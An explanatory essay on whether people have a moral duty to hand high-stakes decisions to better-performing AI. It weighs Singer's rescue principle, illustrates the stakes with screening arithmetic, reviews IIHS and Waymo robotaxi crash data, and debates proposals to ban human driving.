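# Whether there could be a moral duty to hand decisions to better-performing AI

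## The argument that refusing better AI judgment costs lives

Some writers on AI ethics hold that when bad decisions can kill, people have a moral duty to let an AI system decide wherever it decides better than they do. They argue that a worse decision-maker makes more mistakes, and some of them are fatal, so anyone who refuses to hand over the decision accepts deaths that the AI would have prevented. The reasoning could apply to braking a car, reading a mammogram or releasing a defendant before trial. A better-performing AI here is one that produces better outcomes than the people who now decide, on a stated measure and in stated conditions. Handing over a decision means letting the system's output determine what happens, rather than only inform the person who decides.

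Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor and former Pentagon official, made an early version of this argument at a defence-policy conference. She said that humans have a horrible record of deciding who lives and who dies in war, and that if computers came to do it better, the real question would be "can we ethically and lawfully not let the autonomous machines do that". *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports her remark, though its writer had doubts about the idea. A 2016 column in Verdict, a legal commentary site, applied the argument to a ban on human driving, and in 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog extended it to most of the high-stakes decisions a civilization makes. Even *The Artificial Spectator*, a Cosmos Institute essay against leaving moral judgment to machines, concedes that if algorithms handle such problems better,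 "refusing to defer starts to look like negligence".

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system makes some kind of decision better than the people who now make it, on a stated measure and in stated conditions.
2. The difference consists of deaths or serious harm.
3. Handing the decision over costs little else of moral weight.
4. People ought to prevent serious harm when they can do so at small cost.
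5. Therefore the people who now decide ought to hand the decision over.

Evidence can settle much of premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 is a general moral principle, and its best-known defence is the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, written in November 1971, while people in East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. Singer argued that people in rich countries were obliged to help, just as a passer-by ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death. On his view, neither distance nor the presence of other possible rescuers reduces the duty, and doing nothing is wrong rather than merely ungenerous. A hospital therefore could not excuse itself by pointing to other hospitals that still read scans the old way. The *Study Guide* to the essay on the website Utilitarianism.net calls Singer's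 principle the rescue principle, and lists a separate premise that many of the purchases people would have to forgo are morally insignificant. Premise 3 is the corresponding premise in the argument about AI.

Singer stated his principle in a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires people to prevent something bad unless doing so means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. The weak version requires them to act only if they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. Almost anyone can accept the weak version, but its demands are easy to avoid. A patient's wish to have a person think about her case is morally significant, even if it is not worth a life, so under the weak version her hospital may refuse to use the AI. To establish a duty in most real cases, a defender of the argument needs something close to the strong version, which requires the hospital to weigh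 her wish against the deaths that using the AI would prevent.

Singer also explained that a comparable sacrifice could be causing something equally bad, failing to promote an equally important good, or "doing something that is wrong in itself". The third possibility allows for objections that don't depend on results. Someone who believes that a court wrongs a defendant by letting software decide whether he goes free can accept Singer's whole principle and still reject premise 3.

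### The arithmetic

Suppose that people make N decisions of some kind in a year and get a share h of them harmfully wrong, while the AI would get a share a of them wrong. Refusing the AI then costs

N(h − a)

additional errors a year. If the handover itself causes some amount of harm C, in the same units, the net cost of refusal is N(h − a) − C. Refusal costs lives only as long as C stays below N(h − a).

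A hypothetical screening programme reads 100,000 scans a year. Human readers miss 10 cancers per 1,000 scans and the AI misses 6, so refusing the AI means missing 1,000 cancers a year instead of 600. If one in ten of those 400 additional missed cancers leads to a death that earlier treatment would have prevented, refusal results in 40 more deaths a year. These are called statistical lives because a policy will foreseeably save or lose them, but nobody can name the people in advance.

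The handover itself could cause harm if the programme lets its human readers go and a faulty software update later goes unnoticed. If the system reads 10,000 scans while the fault lasts, and misses 56 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6, it misses 500 more cancers. That outweighs the 400 saved, so the programme ends the year with 100 more missed cancers than if it had refused the AI. A trial that finished before the update would have correctly put the AI's error rate at 6 per 1,000 for the period it covered. Much of the dispute over premise 3 concerns harms like this, which come from the changeover and which a head-to-head test cannot detect.

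Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. The Practical Ethics post objects to this because a person's mistakes tend to stay within familiar limits, whereas a machine that does better 99.99% of the time may go wrong in the remaining cases in ways that are more extreme and harder to foresee. In the invented programme, the AI's advantage disappears if the cancers it misses are on average about 1.7 times as dangerous as those that people miss. If they are twice as dangerous, its 600 misses weigh as much as 1,200 human ones. The objection does not refute the formula, but h and a have to measure harm rather than the number of mistakes.

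The figure of 400 is a net one. The AI might find 600 cancers that the human readers miss, but miss 200 that they would have found. Those 200 patients would be worse off under the AI, and they may belong disproportionately to one group. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, warns that overall gains can mask systematic harm to minorities. Singer's passer-by ruins his own clothes to make the rescue, whereas switching to the AI would harm patients who never agreed to it. But the 600 patients whose cancers the human readers miss never agreed to the existing arrangement either.

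### Four things the duty might mean

"Hand over" is ambiguous, and people who agree about the premises may have quite different obligations in mind:

- A duty to consult is an obligation to look at the AI's output where it is already to hand, and to give it whatever weight seems right.
- A duty to use is an obligation to obtain the AI's judgment before deciding, every time. It may require an institution to buy the system and reorganize its work.
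- A duty to follow is an obligation to act on the AI's judgment even when one disagrees. It takes away the override, which is a person's power to set aside the output in a particular case.
- A ban on human decisions is a legal rule that people may no longer make that kind of decision themselves.

Only a duty to follow the AI and a ban fully hand over the decision. A duty to consult or use the AI leaves a person in charge, and it needs different evidence because the premises compare the error rate of people alone, h, with that of the AI alone, a. People who see the AI's output before deciding have their own error rate, u. A duty to use the AI prevents N(h − u) errors, and a duty to follow it prevents a further N(u − a), which may be a negative number. If readers using the AI miss 7 cancers per 1,000, using it finds 300 more cancers in the invented programme, and always following it finds another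 100. If they miss only 5 per 1,000, because they correct some of the AI's mistakes, using it finds 500 more, but always following it would miss 100 of those. Showing that the AI beats unaided people does not establish which of these situations a hospital is in.

Philosophers of knowledge have a similar dispute over whether an expert's verdict should replace one's own reasons or be added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the "track-record" argument for replacement, that if a source reliably outperforms you, adding your own opinion can only reduce accuracy. He rejects this argument and treats the AI's verdict as one weighty reason among others. On his view, users still defer by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority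 disagrees, or when they know something the system plausibly did not consider. These exceptions save lives only if people recognize the situations well enough to bring u below a. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by profession.

### Who would owe it, and in what sense

A driver can choose to give up driving, but a radiologist cannot use a system that her hospital has not bought or the regulator has not approved. Until they do so, any duty to use it falls on the hospital or the state. Berz would similarly shift part of the legal responsibility from the individual clinician to those who design, approve and endorse the systems.

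The state's position also differs because the state can compel people, and a moral duty to do something does not by itself entitle the law to enforce it. John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. Whether coercion is allowed therefore depends on what is now often called third-party risk, which is risk that a decision-maker imposes on people who did not agree to it. A motorist imposes a lot of this risk, but a patient who insists that a human read her own scan imposes very little, so Mill's principle protects her choice even if it is a bad one.

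Moral and legal duties can also differ, so a doctor who refuses to use a better-performing AI could be acting wrongly by the moral argument without being legally negligent. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that existing malpractice law would require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it proved superior. They did not welcome this prospect, and proposed changing the liability rules so that physicians keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. Berz doubts the prediction for English law, where a doctor who makes the wrong choice is negligent only if the choice was unreasonable. To decide this, judges use what lawyers call the negligence calculus, considering how large and serious the risk was, how burdensome the precaution would have been, and how useful the conduct was to society. These factors resemble those in the moral argument, but Berz describes the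 calculus as a framework for judgment and "not a formula". On her account, better statistics alone do not create a legal duty to use a tool; an institution must also have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information to judge its output.

### Where ethical theories part ways

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines act consequentialism as the claim that an act is right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would have produced a better balance of good over bad. Act consequentialists accept premise 4 and would go further, since they recognize a duty to prevent harm even at a large sacrifice, provided the benefit is larger. They can dispute only premises 1 to 3, which concern the facts and how harms and benefits are counted. They need not want anyone to calculate consequences at the bedside. According to the entry, most of them use good results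 as the standard of a right act and not as a method for making decisions, much as an investor who wants the highest return may do best to buy an index fund and stop calculating. A radiologist who simply follows the machine could be acting rightly by that standard.

They disagree about whether bad luck can make an act wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. She acted wrongly if an act is judged by its actual results, but not if it is judged by its foreseeable ones. A hospital that adopts an AI on good evidence and then receives the faulty update is in the same position, unless it should have foreseen the fault.

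Indirect consequentialists judge rules, rights or habits by their overall results, and judge single acts by those rules, rights or habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes the version that uses rules to determine which acts are wrong. Indirect consequentialists are likely to challenge premise 3, because some harms don't show up in any single decision, only when everyone hands decisions to AI. One is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because a machine does the task and they no longer practise it. Another is correlated failure, in which many decisions go wrong at once because they rest on the same system, as in the faulty update. The same approach can also favour the machine, if a general freedom to override it leads to more deaths than it prevents.

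Other philosophers think rights and duties matter apart from results, and the most familiar of these views forbid some choices however good their consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Having software read scans is only faintly similar, because nobody uses the 200 patients who lose as a means of saving the 600 who gain. An objector therefore has to say which right the handover would violate. One candidate comes from Susienka, who argues in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that a person facing life in prison, or the refusal of cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life. The objection in the Cosmos Institute essay concerns the decision-maker instead.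 Drawing on Adam Smith, the writer fears that people who outsource moral judgment will end up able to receive such judgments but not to form them. Both objections are to premise 3 and seem much stronger for a prison sentence than for a mammogram.

Deontologists can also object to premise 4. They usually hold that people may sometimes pursue their own projects even when they could do more good otherwise. Many also distinguish between doing and allowing, and think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

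### What each case tests

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human at the wheel, test premise 1 by raising the question of what must be true before anyone can call a machine safer than human drivers. The proposal to ban human driving tests whether risk to others justifies forcing people to give up a decision they want to keep. Seat belt and helmet laws show how objections from liberty fared against earlier safety rules. The case of a regulator who holds back a safer machine raises the question of whether allowing harm differs morally from doing it.

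Aviation already has a duty to follow, since pilots must obey a collision-avoidance computer. In medicine, that duty is separate from the duty to use AI. A clinician may have to obtain the AI's reading of a scan, but it doesn't follow that she must act on it when she disagrees. Bail decisions raise doubts about premise 2, because an algorithm may predict better than a judge, but the decision involves more than prediction. Deskilling and correlated failure are relevant to premise 3 in all of these fields. Premise 1 is again harder to defend when the proposal is to hand over a civilization's largest decisions. Reading scans is a bounded task with a fixed aim, repeated trials and results that someone can score, and governing may have none of these.

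## What the robotaxi record shows about safety

Robotaxis have driven far enough to test premise 1, the claim that machines do better than people. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes IIHS as an independent nonprofit that has crash-tested ordinary cars since the 1990s. Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which it updated in September 2026.

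### How IIHS compared the crashes

Robotaxi companies report a larger share of their crashes than human drivers do. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report collisions involving their automated vehicles, and until mid-2025 this included trivial ones. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas, and many don't report even those crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes go unreported.

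For *Rise of the machines* (2026), the preprint behind the announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger began with 1,692 company records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or they did not count the event as a crash, as when a parking gate's arm struck a car. That left 736 crashes.

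The researchers then read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene generally did not. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups to be cautious. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

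Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. To calculate the human rate, the researchers divided the number of police-reported crashes in the urban areas around the same four cities by federal estimates of the miles people drove there. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles across 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49, but that figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

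The result depends heavily on how the researchers read the crash descriptions, nearly all of which were partly redacted. If they had kept every driverless Waymo crash among the 736, the company would have had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 1.8 times the human rate. That comparison would be unfair because it would count every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes reported to police. Waymo's true rate would equal the human one if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they excluded. Across all companies, 16% of the rejected reports mentioned some police involvement. Adding that share of Waymo's rejected crashes back in would leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

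The gap varied a good deal by city, as these figures from Teoh and colleagues show:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

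IIHS rounds the Austin figure to 4% in its announcement, but the difference from human drivers means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below that of human drivers, and with one more, 55% above it. The gap in San Francisco may be smaller partly because Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, where driving may be less risky.

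### Waymo's own figures

In July, Quartz (2026) reported Waymo's claim of 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries across more than 220 million miles through March. Waymo's next update, which Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) dates to late September, covers 271.3 million miles through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. In Austin, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes across 21 million miles.

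The 95% figure means that robotaxis had about 3 serious crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in a count as small as 3, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right.

Waymo's researchers built that benchmark themselves, using a method described in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Like IIHS, they start from police-reported crashes and public mileage data, and match the locations and types of road. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human rate to account for the 32% of these crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. They don't correct the serious-injury benchmark this way, so it probably makes human drivers look slightly safer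 than they are.

These choices matter most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest presumably comes from the weighting towards dense streets. Comparing Waymo with people driving on the same streets is reasonable, but a reader who distrusts the weighting should trust the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for that city less. Across all cities, the two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, although they count different crashes over different periods.

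The size of the reduction also depends on which crashes are counted. For the 22 million miles its cars had driven by June 2024, Waymo (2024) reported 84% fewer airbag crashes and 73% fewer injury crashes, but only 48% fewer police-reported crashes. In June 2025 Waymo (2025) changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes, which it argues are more informative about safety than minor property damage. It still offers the figures for minor crashes as downloads. Severe crashes are the relevant ones for the argument about lives, but someone who hears only "95%" may assume that Waymo's cars avoid 95% of all crashes.

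IIHS did its analysis independently of Waymo, but it relied on the company's crash descriptions and on mileage that the company publishes voluntarily. This is not a strong reason to doubt the result, because Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold to erase the 68% difference. Other companies are much harder to judge because their mileage data is missing. The researchers found 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but without mileage data they could not tell whether 41 was many or few.

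### The roads and the people in the comparison

Waymo's cars are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without supervision but only under certain conditions. Jacobs writes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that such vehicles operate only in specific, mapped areas. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had about a fifth of theirs. Since nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, the researchers could not compare Waymo with human drivers on slow roads alone. Slower driving could explain some of the difference, especially in injuries.

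None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash that the comparison would omit because it happened on a freeway. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeway driving onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver who tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, since police databases do not list untouched vehicles for human drivers either.

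That crash was not typical. The same article reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. This makes it harder to attribute the whole result to easy roads, because whether a car hits the one in front depends largely on how it is driven.

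Waymo's cars also travel without passengers between trips, which leaves fewer people to get hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Its injury figures also include people outside the car. Waymo's reply seems right, but empty cars could still account for part of the fall in injuries.

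The human average in these comparisons may include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026) cites National Safety Council figures for 2024 showing that 30% of US road deaths involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% involved speeding. Suppose the same shares applied to the 58 serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark, and no crash involved both. Removing all those crashes, but none of those drivers' miles, would leave 24 expected crashes, and Waymo's 3 would still be 87% fewer. This rough test suggests that bad drivers alone probably don't account for the gap, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should have to beat the average driver or the best one.

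Insurance data show a similar pattern. In a study of about 25 million miles of Waymo driving, which the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, the company had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features.

Waymo's figures all combine results from many versions of its software. If an update last month had made the cars more dangerous, an average over 271 million miles would hardly show it, just as the finished trial of the cancer-screening AI could not reveal a fault that appeared later. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, which would make such a change easier to detect. Waymo's figures also reflect some human help, because its cars can contact remote staff for information in unusual situations.

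### How little the record shows about deaths

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, even with people driving. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.26 in 2023. The agency's newest estimate, reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), is 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. At the 2025 rate, human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would produce

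271.3 million × (1.10 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 3 deaths.

Average drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, so it is unsurprising that the researchers found no fatal Waymo crash. Even over 271.3 million miles, a system as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of causing no deaths. A system half as dangerous would cause 1.5 on average, and with numbers this low, chance can easily hide the difference.

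The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it includes freeways and country roads, and because it counts deaths, while the crash data count vehicles involved in crashes. In the IIHS data, which allow a closer comparison, human drivers in the four urban areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. By the usual 95% standard, Waymo's rate would be clearly lower only if its cars had been in no more than one.

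*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in NHTSA's reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, after Waymo's figures end. A car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Comparisons that count human drivers' crashes regardless of fault have to count crashes like these against Waymo as well.

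Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and does not report them separately. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own model of what its cars would have done, and they cannot include new kinds of crash that the cars might cause.

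The record shows that Waymo's system crashes less than the average human driver on the surface streets where it operates, and far less often in ways that seriously injure people. IIHS's president, David Harkey, similarly said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". This supports a narrower version of premise 1. Since premise 2 covers serious harm as well as death, that is enough for the argument to apply on those streets, but not yet to other companies' cars or to the rest of the road network. The record doesn't support an estimate that Waymo's system could save almost 35,000 lives a year in the United States, because that estimate applies Waymo's 95% figure for serious injuries on city streets to all 36,640 deaths on every kind of road.

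## The proposal to ban human driving

Waymo's record covers a small part of the road network, but some philosophers and lawyers have asked what should follow if machines come to drive more safely than people nearly everywhere. Several conclude that the law should eventually ban people from driving on public roads, leaving driving decisions to machines. In 2016, the Verdict columnist expected regulators to face the question in about twenty years, once driverless cars dominated the roads.

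### Why driving might become wrong

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk anyone else's. Drivers endanger others every day, and the public mostly accepts this as necessary for getting around. It resents risks that transport and convenience don't require, which is why laws against drunk driving have such strong support. Once driverless cars endanger third parties less than human drivers do, anyone who drives adds such an unnecessary risk. Sparrow and Howard call that person "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" and think the law should then forbid people to drive.

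Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, give a fuller argument for a similar conclusion. They suppose that four things have become true of autonomous vehicles, or AVs:

1. Consumers can get them as readily as ordinary cars.
2. They cost about as much.
3. They are about as effective and reliable for the purposes that people use cars for.
4. They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

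They add the principle that nobody may use a means that imposes a significantly higher risk of death or injury on other people when another means to the same end is equally available and about equally effective and costly. Under the four conditions, a person who drives herself to work is using the riskier means, so she acts wrongly.

Bhargava and Berkey defend the principle by asking what makes drunk driving wrong. They think the best explanation is a slightly stronger principle, that people must choose the safer means even if it is modestly more burdensome. To avoid driving drunk, a drinker has to find a sober driver or wait for hours, while someone with an AV at the door only has to get in. They therefore think the claim that driving is wrong under the four conditions should be less controversial than the claim that drunk driving is wrong.

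This asks much less of people than Singer's principle does. Nobody has to give up a trip, or even take the bus, because buses are less flexible, less private and often slower. In *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, Turner (2025) defends a similar principle for harmful practices in general and illustrates it with surgery. Operating on a patient without anaesthetic plausibly became wrong only in the 1840s, when surgeons could get ether and chloroform. Driving could become wrong in the same way, even if people drive no differently than before.

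Much depends on what counts as a "significantly" higher risk. Bhargava and Berkey would include an increase of only 5% or 10% in the risk of death or serious injury to large populations. This standard demands a lot of drivers. If a wife drives 10% more safely than her husband and doesn't mind driving, he would wrong other road users whenever he drove with her as a passenger. Turner sets a higher threshold, requiring both the harm of the old practice and the reduction in harm to be substantial. Waymo's results would meet either threshold on the streets where it operates.

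The other conditions are further from being met. Bhargava and Berkey's argument is about cars that can drive anywhere without human attention, and Sparrow and Howard's is about cars that can at least handle cities and surfaced country roads. Waymo's figures come from mapped parts of five urban areas. The argument therefore does not yet support a general ban, even on its advocates' own terms.

### The comparison with compulsory vaccination

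Bhargava and Berkey compare AVs with vaccines to get from the moral claim to a legal one, which Turner treats as a separate question. People who refuse vaccination endanger others as well as themselves, and herd immunity against the most contagious viruses requires more than 90% to 95% of people to be vaccinated. Bhargava and Berkey expect AVs to work similarly, because cars that communicate can coordinate their movements better when there are more of them. They cite estimates in a European Commission document that AVs would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On those figures, each percentage point saves about 110 lives up to 10% and about 300 between 50% and 90%, so the last people to give up driving would make the most difference.

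They also think a mandate for AVs would be easier to justify than one for vaccines, because it wouldn't require anyone to have an injection and so bodily autonomy wouldn't be at stake. A vaccine replaces one risk with a smaller risk of a different kind, whereas an AV reduces the same risk that its passenger would have faced as a driver.

Waymo's cars crashed less while sharing the streets with human drivers, so much of the benefit seems to arrive without anything like herd immunity, which complicates the comparison with vaccination. This strengthens the case for each person to switch but weakens the case for compelling the last few. AVs also introduce a new risk, because a faulty update or a hack could make thousands of cars fail at once. A traveller could reasonably mind that risk even if her overall chance of dying went down.

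### The libertarian reply

A libertarian can accept that people ought to give up driving and still deny that the state may force them to. The argument starts from Mill's harm principle, which permits coercion only to prevent harm to others. Since drivers obviously can harm others, the libertarian has to say what harm means. If it included any loss of well-being, the state could refuse someone a divorce because it would distress the other spouse. To avoid this, the libertarian counts something as harm only if it violates a person's rights. The argument then runs as follows:

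1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
2. A person who drives, when she could have used an AV, violates nobody's rights.
3. Therefore the state may not force people to use AVs.

Supporters of a ban will reject the second step. They can argue that everyone has a right not to bear unnecessary risks, meaning risks that could be avoided by switching to another activity with the same benefits. That right would explain why the law forbids drunk driving and requires cars to have indicator lights.

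The libertarian replies that the right cannot be so broad. A woman who runs on the pavement when she has a treadmill at home might knock down and badly hurt a pedestrian. She imposes an unnecessary risk, yet hardly anyone would say she violates his rights. People must therefore have a right only against significant unnecessary risks, meaning those above some threshold.

A comparison with driving for fun is then supposed to show that ordinary driving falls below the threshold. Let X be the risk to others from a drive, and Y the smaller risk from the same trip in an AV. A man who goes for a spin on Sunday, when he could have enjoyed himself in front of the television, raises the risk to others from about zero to X. A man who drives to work, when he could have taken an AV, raises it from Y to X, so he adds only

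X − Y,

which is less than X. If the commuter violates other people's rights, the Sunday driver must violate them too. But most people think that the Sunday driver does nothing wrong, so the libertarian concludes that the commuter violates no rights either.

The risk from a single drive is small. A reader's comment under the Verdict column put the rate at one fatal accident for every 1.08 million miles, a figure that also appears in the philosophical literature. This overstates the risk by a factor of about 86. The comment's own 2014 totals for the United States, 32,675 deaths over 3,026 billion miles, work out to one death for every 93 million miles. The mistake probably came from the rate of 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. Correcting it helps the libertarian, because a ten-mile drive then has roughly a 1 in 9 million chance of ending in a death, and some of those deaths are the driver's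 own.

Bhargava and Berkey would not concede, because they accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is already often wrong. Many readers will find that hard to believe, but the libertarian's argument relies on the opposite intuition and offers little else to persuade someone who doesn't share it.

The argument also assumes that only the amount of added risk matters. On Bhargava and Berkey's principle, it matters too how much a person would have to give up to avoid the risk. Television is a poor substitute for a drive to someone who loves driving, whereas an AV gets the commuter to work at the same time for the same money. The commuter could therefore be wrong to drive even though he adds less risk than the Sunday driver, because he has less reason to add it.

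The threshold has to apply to each mile rather than to whole trips, because the libertarian also wants to allow long pleasure trips, even one across the country. A sober drive of 3,000 miles endangers others far more than a drunk drive of five miles, so a threshold for whole trips that permitted the first would also permit the second. Since pleasure drives are allowed, the threshold must be at least X per mile, and a practice adds more danger than that only if it more than doubles the danger of an ordinary drive. Drunk driving does, but it is doubtful that a car without indicator lights is more than twice as dangerous as the same car with them. The argument therefore probably doesn't justify the rule requiring indicators, which the libertarian wants to keep.

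Verdict's columnist draws a different lesson from turn indicators, arguing that the law requires cars to be safe enough and that this standard rises as the alternatives improve. Few cars had indicators before the 1940s, and hand signals still work, but nobody would now defend selling a car without them.

### How similar driving is to drunk driving

Compton and Berning (2015), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, summarize evidence on drunk driving from a study in Virginia Beach. For 20 months, researchers went to crashes at all hours and tested more than 3,000 of the drivers involved. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time of day and tested drivers travelling in the same direction who had not crashed. NHTSA, which commissioned the study, reports that drivers with a breath alcohol level of .08, then the legal limit in every state, were about 4 times as likely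 to crash as sober drivers, and those at .15 were 12 times as likely. The full report, of the same title, adjusts for age and gender and gives 3.93 times the risk at .08 and 2.07 times at .05.

Setting the risk of a sober human driver at 1, and using the reductions that IIHS found for Waymo, gives this comparison:

| Choice | Risk | Risk of the safer choice | Ratio | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
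| Driving at .08 instead of sober | 3.93 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.93 |
| Driving at .05 instead of sober | 2.07 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Driving sober instead of riding in a Waymo, police-reportable crashes | 1 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| Driving sober instead of riding in a Waymo, injury crashes | 1 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.81 |

The match is rough. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison included some who were drunk, so the true figure for sober drivers is a little below 1, and driving conditions in Virginia Beach differ from those in Phoenix. Still, calling a human driver a drunk robot is more than rhetoric, because the proportional increase in danger from Waymo's system to a sober person is about the same as from a sober person to a driver with a blood alcohol level of .08.

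The added risks differ much more. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, driving ten miles instead of taking a Waymo adds about a 1 in 36,000 chance of a crash. Driving those miles at .08 instead of sober adds about 1 in 8,400. No improvement in AVs can close this gap, because even if AVs never crashed, choosing to drive would add only a sober driver's entire crash risk, and driving at .05 instead of sober adds more than that. In 2015, a driver at .05 was within the legal limit everywhere in the United States.

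The libertarian's argument depends on the last column, which allows a threshold that forbids driving at .08 but permits driving sober. Bhargava and Berkey could use the ratio, but they say that their argument doesn't require the two reductions in risk to be similar in size. It is enough for them that each risk is significant and easy to avoid. The numbers therefore don't settle the dispute, but they do show that a sober driver endangers people less than a drunk one does.

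### Whether a law may add up small risks

A legislature considering a ban is deciding about many years of driving, not one ten-mile trip. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers half a million miles. At the US death rate for 2025, that means one death for about every 180 such drivers. The risk from a single trip may therefore fall far below a threshold that the risk from a lifetime of driving approaches or exceeds.

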